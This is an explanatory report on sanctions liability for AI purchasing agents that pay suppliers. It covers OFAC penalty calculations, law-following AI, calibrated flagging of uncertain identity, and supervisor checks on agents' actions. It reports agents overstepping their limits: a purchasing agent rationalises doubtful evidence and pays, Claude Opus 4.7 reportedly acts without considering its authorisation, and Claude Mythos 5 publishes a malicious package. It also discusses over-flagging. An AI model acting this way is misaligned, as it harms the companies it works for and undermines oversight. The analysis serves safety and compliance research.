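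An agent's logs may become evidence against the company that uses it. Suppose the purchasing agent writes in its log that the company that passed screening has a Turkish address, guesses that the Dubai company is a sales office, and pays. Even if no employee reads the log, a UK prosecutor could argue that the buyer had reasonable cause to suspect a problem, because the evidence was in its own files. OFAC also considers whether a company had reason to know of a breach from readily available information.

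### What a $200,000 mistake could cost

The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the transaction. The fixed sum has been $377,700 since January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). If the agent pays $200,000 to a listed party that it failed to recognise, the maximum is $400,000, because twice the payment exceeds the fixed sum. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation each year, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data.

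OFAC then works out a base penalty, the starting point for the final figure, from two questions. One is whether the case is egregious, a label OFAC reserves for serious cases and bases mainly on wilfulness, recklessness and awareness. The other is whether the company disclosed the breach voluntarily. *Export and sanctions penalties increased*, a trade law bulletin, describes the rules for the cells of the resulting matrix, which give these amounts at current rates:

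| | Voluntary disclosure | No voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $100,000 (half the payment) | $377,700 (the schedule amount) |
| Egregious | $200,000 (half the maximum) | $400,000 (the maximum) |

An honest failure to recognise the party would probably fall in the top row, where disclosure lowers the base penalty by $277,700. The *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* set the "schedule amount" in steps. According to the law firm Willkie (2020), it is $200,000 for a payment of at least $100,000 but less than $200,000, and it equals the fixed statutory sum for a payment of $200,000 or more. If the agent had paid one dollar less, the base penalty without disclosure would have been $200,000 instead of $377,700. For the original $18,400 payment to Karsova, the base penalty would be $25,000 without disclosure and $9,200 with it.

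These steps produce odd results for agents that make many tiny payments. Any transaction below $1,000 has a schedule amount of $1,000. If a company's agent made 10,000 payments of 14 cents to a listed data provider, the company would have spent $1,400, but its base penalty would be $10 million without disclosure and $700 with it. OFAC is unlikely to demand the larger sum, because the base penalty is only a starting point. Still, the company would have an unusually strong reason to look for its own mistakes and report them.

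The maximum penalty also depends on the law under which OFAC listed the party. If OFAC had used the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act, as it did for the app developer that Apple paid, the maximum would be $1,876,699 per breach, and this would also be the base penalty for an egregious case without disclosure.

A company can lose its chance to disclose a breach voluntarily if its bank stops the payment. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) tell a bank that receives instructions to wire money to a blocked person to freeze the funds and report this to OFAC. Under the enforcement guidelines, a company's own report does not count as voluntary if a third party had to notify OFAC of the same breach because it blocked or rejected the transaction. If the manufacturer's bank recognises the listed supplier that the agent missed and freezes the payment, the supplier never receives the money,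 but the manufacturer's base penalty may be $377,700 instead of $100,000.

OFAC adjusts the base penalty up or down. Substantial cooperation without voluntary disclosure generally brings a reduction of 25 to 40 percent, which could lower a $377,700 penalty to $226,620. A first violation generally brings a reduction of up to 25 percent. OFAC also considers the harm to the aims of the sanctions, the company's size and experience, how soon after the listing the breach occurred, and what the company did to fix the cause. It credited IMG Academy for a clean record, cooperation, and a new compliance programme introduced after the school changed owners.

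The quality of a company's screening also affects the penalty. For example, two manufacturers' agents might make the same $200,000 payment. The first company tested its search tool with altered names, assigned staff to review doubtful cases, and found the breach in its own audit. The second switched off approximate matching because it produced too many alerts, and ignored an employee's warning. Both are liable, but OFAC could treat the second case as reckless and therefore egregious. If only the first company disclosed its breach, its base penalty would be $100,000, while the second company's could be $400,000.

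A company needs records to show that its screening was sound. OFAC can bring a case up to ten years after a breach, and since March 2025 it has required companies to keep sanctions records for ten years. The developer may have retired the model by then. In Arbel and colleagues' story, investigators face this problem after three months, because some of the agents no longer exist. A company that saves the search results, the tool calls and the list version used can show what its agent checked, even if it can no longer rerun the model.

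### Who answers for the agent

The company that deploys the agent is the most obvious party to hold liable. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that it is difficult to hold a founder vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong, when autonomous agents act without oversight. Strict liability largely avoids this difficulty in civil sanctions cases. The payment to a listed party came from the manufacturer's account, so OFAC can treat it as the manufacturer's own act without showing that the agent did anything wrong.

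The bank that processes the payment has its own duty not to deal with listed parties, so it can be liable as well as the manufacturer. In October 2026, the US Treasury announced $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America for failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and alleged sanctions violations (Appel, 2026, *BoA pays $1.21B for AML lapses and alleged sanctions violations*).

Banks also worry about payments that a customer never wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. That gap matters in a refund dispute but barely affects sanctions liability, because a payment to a listed party is unlawful even if the customer authorised every detail.

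The developer of the model is further from the transaction. IEEPA also forbids causing a violation, and OFAC has used this rule against foreign companies that caused US banks to process forbidden payments. No published OFAC case appears to apply it to a developer whose model misidentified a customer's supplier. A developer that also runs the payment service is more exposed, because it handles the money itself. Otherwise, the manufacturer may try to recover its loss under its contract with the developer. The contract can shift the cost of a penalty to the developer, but the manufacturer remains liable to OFAC.

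An individual user can be liable too, since sanctions bind people as well as companies. A consumer whose shopping agent pays a listed seller is in the same legal position as the manufacturer. An employee who typed the order is a less likely target unless they knew or ignored something important. But OFAC does pursue individuals. Its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026) of 10 September includes a settlement with one.

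### What officials have said about agents that pay

No sanctions authority appears to have published separate liability rules for AI agents. Financial officials have mostly discussed who sent the agent. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that two questions recurred in officials' comments on 16 November 2026: how to keep institutions accountable for the agents they deploy, and how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

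Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, wants to keep long-standing consumer protections as companies adopt AI, according to *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026). *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a congressional hearing in September where lawmakers questioned Circle, which issues a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value), about the identity controls needed when software starts a payment. The Treasury's FinCEN has proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to run sanctions compliance programmes, according to *Sanctions 2026* (Chambers, 2026). Many payments between agents use stablecoins, so the requirement could add a check to them.

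OFAC's guidance on name matches gives steps that an agent could follow, though OFAC's most relevant recent texts do not address agents specifically. The first step is to find out which list produced an alert, because screening tools often mix OFAC's lists with those of other agencies and vendors. If the alert concerns an unlisted company that the 50 Percent Rule may block, OFAC recommends considering referral to a supervisor or compliance department before acting, because the law may require freezing the property instead of simply refusing the deal. OFAC also notes that some tools leave out names it has labeled "weak aliases" on its list, so an agent may get no alert and no indication that its tool skipped those names.

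The banks along the payment's route also matter. In a notice of 5 October 2026, OFAC warned foreign banks that still do business with Iran or its financial sector that they risk sanctions. If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank knowingly engaged in certain activities, it can restrict or prohibit the bank's correspondent accounts, the accounts at US banks through which foreign banks move dollars. It publishes orders restricting accounts in the Federal Register and puts banks barred from having such accounts on the separate CAPTA List.

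A purchasing agent's lawful payment to an innocent supplier can fail. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) points out that the cause may be a bank several steps away that the company never chose. The failure does not by itself make the purchase illegal. But if the agent keeps trying other routes until one works, it could send the money through a bank it has not checked, and the company's own bank could see the retries as an attempt to evade sanctions.

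### Whether the law should address the agent itself

Legal scholars disagree about whether duties on people and companies are enough. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes benefits or injuries. He and Ian Ayres have also argued that, because AI agents lack intentions, the law should apply objective standards such as reasonable care to their use. Civil sanctions law is already stricter than that, since a person or company can breach it even after taking reasonable care.

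Arbel and colleagues think human liability is necessary but will not be enough. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells one AI agent from another so that the law can penalise the right one. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate. An A-corp that broke the law would lose money its agents need for their goals, and they expect this to make the agents careful. The argument applies even if agents are not conscious, as long as they respond to incentives.

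Thin identification is easy for the Ohio payment because the money came from the manufacturer's account. It becomes more useful when several companies' agents arrange one purchase and each company blames another. A-corps might make screening harder, because a listed person could own many of them and an agent paying one would have to trace its ownership as it would any other company's. A penalty would also have little effect on an A-corp that held only $5,000. Its owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, which is a more lenient standard than the strict liability a company faces under sanctions law today.

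Another approach is to build respect for the law into the agent. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break core constitutional and criminal laws, even when their principals tell them to. The paper proposes imposing legal duties directly on agents without necessarily giving them the rights of a person. Since language models can read ordinary legal texts, nobody would need to translate each law into code. Kolt discusses the related idea of "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Kolt sees obstacles to this, because lawmakers did not write existing law for such agents and the agents may come to shape the law themselves.

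Laws can also conflict. US sanctions on Cuba bind foreign subsidiaries of American companies, but an EU regulation forbids companies in the EU to comply with some of those sanctions. An agent instructed to follow the law while buying for the manufacturer's French subsidiary could not obey both without official permission from one side, and the instruction would give it no way to choose between them.

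### A law-following agent that has the facts wrong

A commitment to following the law could have helped prevent some of the breaches described earlier. Privilege Underwriters knew that a listed person owned its customer but misunderstood the 50 Percent Rule. An agent that read the rule correctly and insisted on obeying it would have stopped. The same commitment might have restrained Claude Opus 4.7, which accepted that it had reached a real company and barely considered whether it had permission.

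Apple's case was different because its software treated "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." as different companies, an error that a stronger commitment to obeying sanctions law would not have fixed. Similarly, an agent with the rule "never pay a listed party" will pay Karsova if it wrongly classifies Karsova as unlisted. The mistake would not breach the criminal laws that O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise, since the US offence requires wilfulness. The agent could therefore be fully law-following in their sense and still leave its owner with a civil penalty.

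If the agent could pay only when certain that the party is unlisted, it would pay nobody, because no check gives certainty. Its rule therefore has to specify how much doubt is acceptable and how much checking is enough, and strict liability does not define either.

The expected penalty gives a rough idea of what more checking is worth. In the freight company example, a counterparty with a "no match" result had about a 1 in 95,000 chance of being listed if the software missed 1 percent of listed parties, and about 1 in 2,600 if it missed 36 percent. For a $200,000 payment with a base penalty of $377,700, the expected penalty is

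```
good software:  $377,700 / 95,000 = about $4
poor software:  $377,700 / 2,600  = about $145
```

If the authorities discovered every breach, a $20 company registry search that settled the question would be worth buying in the second case but not the first. If they discovered only one in 20, the expected penalty would fall to about $7 even with poor software, and a company that cared only about penalties would skip the search.

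An agent that reasons this way weighs the penalty for breaking the law against the benefit, which advocates of law-following AI want to avoid. They could reply that an agent committed to the purpose of sanctions would search anyway, because funding a listed party does harm whether or not anyone finds out. That is a good reason to prefer such an agent to one that only minimises penalties. But the first agent would still have to notice that the Dubai Karsova's identity was unresolved before it could decide to search.

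## Training models to recognise and flag uncertain identity

Developers could train agents to flag payments to parties they cannot identify. Flagging means stopping before acting, reporting that the party's identity is unresolved, and stating what evidence would resolve it.

With the two Karsovas, the agent would have to notice that the order fits both companies and that the choice affects whether the payment is lawful. It would then estimate the chance that the payee is a forbidden party and look for evidence to settle the matter. If it found none, it would stop and ask the manager which company the order refers to and who owns the Dubai one.

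An agent also needs to investigate before it decides not to act. Lin and colleagues included 175 cases in SafeActBench in which the agent should take no action, but only after completing the investigation that shows why. Agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22 to 63 percent of runs, depending on the model and harness, and the best configuration handled 73 percent of these cases correctly. An agent that rejects the Karsova order without opening either record avoids a breach, but the manager still does not know whether to pay.

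### When a flag is worth its cost

Suppose an unlawful payment costs the manufacturer $1,000,000 in penalties, legal fees and lost business, and refusing an innocent supplier costs $500. A review by a member of staff costs $50 and always gives the right answer. If p is the probability that the law forbids paying this supplier, the expected costs are

```
pay:     p x $1,000,000
refuse:  (1 - p) x $500
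review:  $50
```

Paying is cheaper than a review when p is below 50/1,000,000, so the agent should pay when p is below 0.005 percent. Refusing is cheaper than a review when 1 − p is below 50/500, so the agent should refuse when p is above 90 percent. It should flag anything in between. The table applies this rule to probabilities from earlier examples.

| Evidence | Chance of a match | Cheapest action |
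|---|---|---|
| Search finds nothing; software misses 1% of listed parties | 0.001% | Pay |
| Search finds nothing; software misses 36% | 0.04% | Review |
| Common name agrees, birth date differs | 0.4% | Review |
| Common name agrees | 1.8% | Review |
| Rare name agrees | 99% | Refuse |

In the earlier example, the company dismissed any match with a probability below 0.5 percent, including the one with a common name and a different birth date. At these costs, that would be a bad decision, because a 0.4 percent chance of losing $1,000,000 is an average loss of $4,000.

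If the software is poor, even a search that finds no match needs a review. Reviewing all 10,000 of a company's suppliers would cost $500,000, so the company would do better to improve the software or have the agent gather cheap evidence first. A $1 registry search that settles half the cases saves an average of $25 per supplier in review costs.

The upper threshold depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose they wrongly clear 3 percent of listed parties. If p is 50 percent, a review costs about $15,050 on average, nearly all of it from breaches, while a refusal costs $250. The agent should refuse whenever p is above about 1.5 percent, and the lower threshold barely changes.

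### Why the probability has to be right

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the event occurs. For example, 50 to 60 percent of the pairs that a model scores between 0.5 and 0.6 should be true matches (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*).

A model can be right about most alerts and still lead an agent to break sanctions. Suppose 1,000 alerts rest on a common name alone, and 18 of them are true matches. A calibrated model gives each alert a 1.8 percent probability of being a true match, so the agent sends all 1,000 to review, at a cost of $50,000. A model that gives each alert a probability of zero is right 98.2 percent of the time, but the agent then makes 18 unlawful payments, which cost $18 million.

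If nearly all of a model's scores are close to 0 or 100, as in the Federal Reserve study, few cases fall between the thresholds, so the agent has little to flag. Kamsteeg and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained to match records of products, publications, songs and companies. Its scores were close to 0 or 1 even on the data where it made the most mistakes.

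The average gap between the model's scores and the actual share of matches ranged from 0.004 for publications to 0.055 for companies. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on separate labelled pairs, which can pull extreme scores towards the middle. It reduced the gap for companies to 0.042. But it leaves the scores in the same order, so it cannot distinguish a listed party from an unrelated one if the model gave both the same score.

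Even the gap of 0.004 is about 80 times the 0.00005 threshold at which the agent should start flagging. An average can also hide large errors. On one set of products, the gap averaged 0.019 but reached 0.93 in the worst group of scores. Checking a model at the lower threshold takes a lot of data. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.005 percent of the parties an agent clears are listed, a company would have to check about 60,000 of them and find none listed.

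A model's probabilities also reflect how common matches were in its training data. Suppose half the training pairs were matches, and the model gives a new pair a 95 percent probability of being a match. The evidence favours a match by 19 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 of the pairs the agent meets are matches, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1.9 percent. The agent should flag this pair, but it would refuse the supplier if it used the uncorrected figure. One solution is for the model to estimate only how strongly the evidence favours a match, and for ordinary software to combine this with the prior probability of a match, as in the Fellegi-Sunter model.

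An agent's wording is not a reliable sign of doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75 percent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When prompts left out whom or what the question was about, the models still attempted 471 answers, and only 27 of these stated an assumption or noted the missing context. A company therefore cannot rely on searching an agent's messages for words like "probably" to find doubtful payments.

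### Scoring that does not reward guessing

Models may guess at an identity instead of flagging uncertainty partly because of how developers score them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Letting the model search for evidence does not remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

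They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

```
p - (1 - p) x t/(1 - t)
```

which is above zero only when p is above t. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

The cost rule for flagging fits the same formula. If a flag earns 0 points and each point stands for the $50 cost of a review, the scores are:

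| Agent's choice | Supplier is forbidden | Supplier is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −19,999 | +1 |
| Refuse | +1 | −9 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 |

The 9-point penalty corresponds to requiring 90 percent confidence before refusing, and the 19,999-point penalty to requiring 99.995 percent confidence before paying. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base penalties on real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the use and the users. A company can at least estimate the cost of a sanctions breach. But a model would learn little from a huge penalty that it almost never received. Developers would therefore have to include far more listed parties in training than an agent meets in practice, and adjust the penalties to compensate for the difference.

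Kalai and colleagues make a theoretical argument about answering questions and do not test the scheme on identity. Their definition of an error also leaves out ambiguous requests, such as a question about phones from someone who means landlines. "Pay Karsova" is ambiguous in the same way, so a scoring scheme for purchasing agents would also have to give credit for asking which company the manager means.

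### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence, q, with each answer. The reward was

```
correct - (q - correct)^2
```

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99 points, while a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer with 10 percent confidence loses only 0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

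The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each depended on two paragraphs of evidence. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After training that rewarded only right answers, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03, and accuracy fell only from 63.0 to 62.1 percent. Prompting the model that had been rewarded only for right answers to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34.

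The benefit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the new reward and 0.46 with the conventional one. Damani and colleagues tested only question answering and mathematics, so their results do not show how well the method would work on questions of identity.

The squared penalty also suits sanctions poorly. If the true chance of a match is 1 percent and the model reports zero, its average penalty is only 0.0001 points higher than if it had reported 1 percent, so training would barely correct the error. For the manufacturer, the same error means skipping a $50 review and facing an expected loss of $10,000. A logarithmic penalty would punish such errors much more heavily. However, Damani and colleagues show that combining it with a reward for right answers can favour wrong ones, because the model can choose an answer that is sure to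 be wrong and give it zero confidence. The model could not do this if its only task were to state the probability that two given records match.

### Training models to ask

Calibration helps a model stop when it is uncertain, but the model also has to ask a useful question. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes the training experiment closest to the problem of uncertain identity. It used dialogues in which a shop customer refers to an item and several items may fit the description. The model could ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position before naming an item. It gained 1 point for naming the right item, lost 1 point for naming a wrong one, and lost 0.1 points for each question.

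Before training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 52 percent of the clear cases but only 26 percent of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of help, such as adding an item to the cart. It averaged 0.49 points, less than the 0.58 it would have scored by never asking.

The researchers then wrote a program that knew the right item and found the most informative question at each step. After training to imitate this program, the model asked a question in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones, and its average rose to 0.94. Further training with two standard reinforcement learning methods did not improve on this. The researchers' own method left the imitating model unchanged and trained only a small component to choose between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer. It matched the imitating model overall and did better on the hardest cases. Almost all its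 choices followed the rule of asking as long as more than one candidate remained.

The set-up made it easy for the model to know when to ask, because it received a list of candidates that had only one item in clear cases. A purchasing agent may see one Karsova when two exist, and would then have no sign from the list that it should ask. The simulated customer also always answered correctly. The reward set a low standard for certainty, too. When one question is enough to settle the matter, asking it and then answering correctly earns 0.9 points, so guessing scores better on average whenever the model is more than 95 percent sure. An agent that applied this standard to sanctions would take far too many risks.

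In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used separate rewards for when a model asks and what it asks. The model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query, and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The reward for the question itself increased with how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer, as estimated by a fixed copy of the model.

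In one example, a user asked for an amount that a table listed for both 2018 and 2019. A model that relied on prompting alone asked for "more context", received the same request reworded, and answered incorrectly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

On questions about financial tables and text, the trained model asked for clarification on 87 percent of ambiguous queries and 26 percent of clear ones. Only about 16 percent of the queries were ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of its requests concerned clear queries. When trained without the reward for when to ask, the model asked about only 17 percent of the ambiguous queries. Prompting worked less well than training. One prompt made the model ask every time, and another led it to ask about clear queries more often than ambiguous ones. Li and colleagues tested only question answering, and GPT-4o simulated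 a user who always knew what they meant.

### What training data for identity could look like

No published study appears to have trained a model to flag uncertain identity in sanctions records, and a model could not learn to do this directly from existing data. Smith and colleagues allowed only "positive" and "negative" as labels, and the analysts who labelled the pairs of records could consult outside sources in difficult cases. A pair may therefore have a definite label that the two records alone do not justify, and a model trained on that pair would learn to guess.

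In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether two mentions in sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. The models could answer "same", "different" or, if the evidence was insufficient, "ambiguous". In five of the pairs, two different people had identical names. When the models saw only the names, none of their 25 answers about these pairs was correct. When they also saw evidence from the sources about each person, 24 were correct and the other was "ambiguous".

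The answer key for these pairs contains only "same" and "different", so a model earns no credit for recognising that identical names cannot establish whether two people are the same. Names could also make a model less accurate. With names included, Qwen3-8B wrongly merged ten pairs of people that it had correctly told apart using the historical evidence alone.

Developers could create training data for flagging uncertain identity by taking real pairs of records and removing the information that shows whether they match. This is a proposal, but Damani and colleagues did something similar when they removed paragraphs of evidence. The two Khalid Mehmoods on Pakistan's list could provide several examples. Developers would mix these with pairs that the model can resolve.

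| What the model receives | Desired response |
|---|---|
| Both men's records with their identity numbers | Different people |
| Only the names and country, with a lookup tool that can supply the numbers | Look up the numbers, then answer "different people" |
| Only the names and country, with a lookup tool that finds nothing | Flag the case and ask for the identity numbers |
| Two records of one man with the same identity number, one of them without an address | Same person |

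Developers need to remove the deciding information carefully. Each man's record has an internal reference that contains his identity number, so a model could still find the answer if they deleted only the identity number field. The fathers' names, Muhammad Khan and Haji Muhammad, differ but could still refer to the same man, because "Haji" can be a title for someone who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca. Developers would have to estimate the probability of a match from the remaining information, and should label a pair "cannot tell" only if that probability falls between the two thresholds.

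The resolvable pairs should also have gaps, or the model may learn to flag every incomplete record. Developers should remove fields equally often from matching and non-matching pairs, so that a missing field gives no clue to the answer. They should keep the people in the test data out of the training data, as Chen and Zhang did between their development and test sets. A model might still have learned a deleted identity number from the public lists, so some test cases should use invented people and companies.

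Training could then combine the points for paying, refusing and flagging with a reward for the question the model asks, similar to the one Li and colleagues used. Asking for the men's identity numbers would earn a high reward because the answer would settle the case, but asking for their nationality would earn almost nothing because both men are on a Pakistani list.

### Training against biased reasoning

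An agent may also have good evidence and explain it away, as the purchasing agent did when it guessed that the Dubai company was the Turkish firm's sales office. Anthropic found this kind of bias in Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package. The researchers showed separate copies of the model individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the model had been during the task to interpret these results as signs of a real system.

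Developers could run the same test on identity by giving a fresh copy of the model only the two supplier records, asking for the probability of a match, and comparing the answer with the working agent's estimate. A large difference would suggest that trying to complete the order had distorted the agent's judgement.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the bias, but found that training can reduce it. When it added more alignment training environments (tasks meant to teach a model the conduct its developer intends), the model showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the improvement in its newest models. The result suggests that a model can learn to treat evidence more fairly on tasks it has not practised. However, Anthropic did not test the model on supplier records, and less bias alone would not make an agent raise a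 question it had overlooked, as Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked its lack of authorisation.

### Whether models would flag everything

The main objection to training models to flag uncertain identity is that they would flag everything, and reviewers would stop reading the flags. The scoring scheme above encourages over-flagging because a flag never loses points, while an unlawful payment loses 19,999. A model that cannot judge probabilities well therefore scores best by flagging almost every case.

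Models trained to flag uncertainty may ask unnecessary questions. The model that Li and colleagues trained asked for clarification on about a quarter of the queries that were already clear. Greater caution can also replace one kind of failure with another. When Lin and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 in a different harness, the share of single-action cases in which it acted too early fell from 66 to 29 percent. But the share in which it never acted rose from 1 to 37 percent, so its overall failure rate hardly changed.

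Other results suggest that over-flagging is avoidable. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's imitating model asked no unnecessary questions in clear cases, although the candidate list made such cases easy to recognise. Li and colleagues' model asked for clarification on only 6 and 9 percent of questions in two general knowledge sets that it had not trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a trained questioner improved agents' success rates by 3.7 percent on average and added only 0.3 steps per task. It recommends that agents ask only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user.

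The cost rule can account for that burden. If reviewers are so busy that another flag effectively costs $200 instead of $50, the agent should pay below 0.02 percent and refuse above 60 percent, so it flags fewer cases. Developers who keep the review cost at $50 while the queue grows would train the agent to flag too often.

To find out whether a model flags too much, developers should measure its flag rate separately for cases that the records can resolve and cases they cannot. A model that flags only 2 percent of payments is still of little use if most of those flags concern suppliers it could have identified with one more search.

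Developers also need to count the errors in cases that were not flagged. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a system in which two language models matched merchants to records and sent 367 doubtful rows to review. Another 46 rows were not sent to review because both models wrongly reported that no record matched. These errors remained even when the researchers set the confidence threshold to zero. Two other models together found a correct record for only 22 of the 46.

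The paper therefore recommends checking a sample of the accepted answers, especially the "no match" ones. In sanctions work, testers would have to plant listed parties in the sample, as supervisors do when they test banks.

A third measure is how often the answer to a flag settles the case by moving the probability below the lower threshold or above the upper one. If a flag reads "Can you confirm this supplier?" and the manager says yes, the answer provides almost no information about who owns the Dubai company. A low rate would show that the flags take up reviewers' time without resolving identities.

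Each of these measures can be misleading on its own, because a model can minimise its flag rate by never flagging and avoid misses among unflagged cases by flagging everything. Developers could compare models fairly by letting each one flag the same share of cases, say 2 percent, and counting how many listed parties it pays in the other 98 percent.

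## Checks between the agent's decision and the transaction

A model trained to flag doubtful suppliers stops a payment only if it detects a reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly ever raised the question of permission, and the Ohio purchasing agent treated a magazine article as confirmation of its guess about the Dubai company. Companies using agents therefore also need checks that run on every payment, however confident the agent is.

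### Evidence that can authorise a change

Beránek proposes such a check for agents that maintain identity records. The agent can search, guess and reason with anything it finds, but a separate program, the supervisor, controls lasting changes to the records, such as merging two companies' records into one.

New material first goes into quarantine. If the system detects no conflict with what it already holds, the agent may use the material, marked "unverified". A separate process must approve evidence for one specific claim before it can support a change. For example, a registry entry might show that two names belong to the same company but not who owns it. The agent can't approve evidence itself, and neither its confidence nor the number of pages that agree is enough for approval. The supervisor also works out which claims a change requires, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

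The supervisor allows the change if approved evidence supports every required claim, and rejects it if approved evidence contradicts one. If support is missing or a conflict remains, it defers the change. Just before saving, it checks that the records, evidence and policy are still the versions it evaluated.

In Beránek's hypothetical example, Acme Global owns the brand Acme Cloud. Acme AI, Inc. is a separate startup in a related field, and some media reports confuse it with the brand. An agent finds a blog post speculating about a partnership, decides that Acme AI and Acme Cloud are the same, and proposes to merge Acme AI's record into Acme Global's. Searches of a trade directory and a news index then return three items that seem to agree, but all of them trace back to one promotional announcement. None establishes that the two are one legal entity, so the supervisor defers the merge. It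 would allow a merge if legal records showed that one company had changed its name.

Acme Global has also bought a company called BetaTech, but the supervisor would not merge the two companies' records just because of the purchase. This suits sanctions work, because applying the 50 Percent Rule requires keeping companies separate and recording who owns them.

Nobody has built or tested this design. The supervisor can discount the three items only if the system has recorded their common origin, and it will authorise a wrong change if the approval process accepts a false document. A supervisor that deferred everything would look perfectly safe, so Beránek's test plan counts the resolvable cases that the supervisor leaves unresolved.

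The proposal covers identity records, but a company could apply the same rule to payments. It might require support for three claims: that the payee is the supplier the manager meant, that the account belongs to that supplier, and that sanctions do not cover the supplier. The article about the Turkish firm's exports supports none of these, so the company would hold the payment to Dubai.

### What an identifier settles

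A unique identifier is often the best evidence of whether two records refer to the same party. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a single company or other organisation, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. If an invoice and a sanctions list carry the same LEI, differences in how they spell the name hardly matter.

Most suppliers do not have an LEI. GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026) counts about 3.39 million LEI records worldwide, while the UK company register alone has more than five million companies. Many holders also let their codes lapse. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs, calculated from GLEIF's April 2026 statistics that 38 percent of operating entities' codes had lapsed. The rate was 60 percent in the United States and 55 percent in the UK, but 15 percent in India, where the central bank ties LEIs to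 banking obligations. A lapsed code still points to the same company, but the name and address on record may be out of date.

LEIs are even less useful for identifying owners. Only about 141,000 records, or 4 percent, name a parent company, and individual owners are not recorded as parents. So the listed businessman behind the Dubai Karsova would be missing even if the company had a current LEI.

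National registration numbers cover far more companies, but the same number can exist in two countries, so software has to compare the country and register too. Passport numbers usually change on renewal, and some people hold two passports. Suppose two records of the same person show the same passport number half the time, and records of different people do so 1 time in 10 million. In the Fellegi-Sunter model, a matching number multiplies the odds that the records describe the same person by 5 million, but a different number only halves them. An agent should never clear a listed name just because the passport number differs. Different lifelong national identity numbers, like those of the two Khalid Mehmoods, are much better evidence that two records describe different people.

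An identifier also has to belong to the party in the transaction. Anyone can print a real company's registration number on an invoice, and Beránek notes that an LEI's existence does not prove that a particular mention refers to its holder. A company's own supplier codes can also mislead. In another of Beránek's examples, a source gives the code SUP-041 to one supplier, retires it, and later gives it to an unrelated one. Software that treats matching codes as proof of identity would merge the two suppliers, so it needs to record the dates when each code was valid.

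A separate check must confirm that the account belongs to the supplier. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let payers check whether the payee's name matches the name on the account. The name check would catch an account in a different name, but not the Dubai company's account, which does belong to a company called Karsova.

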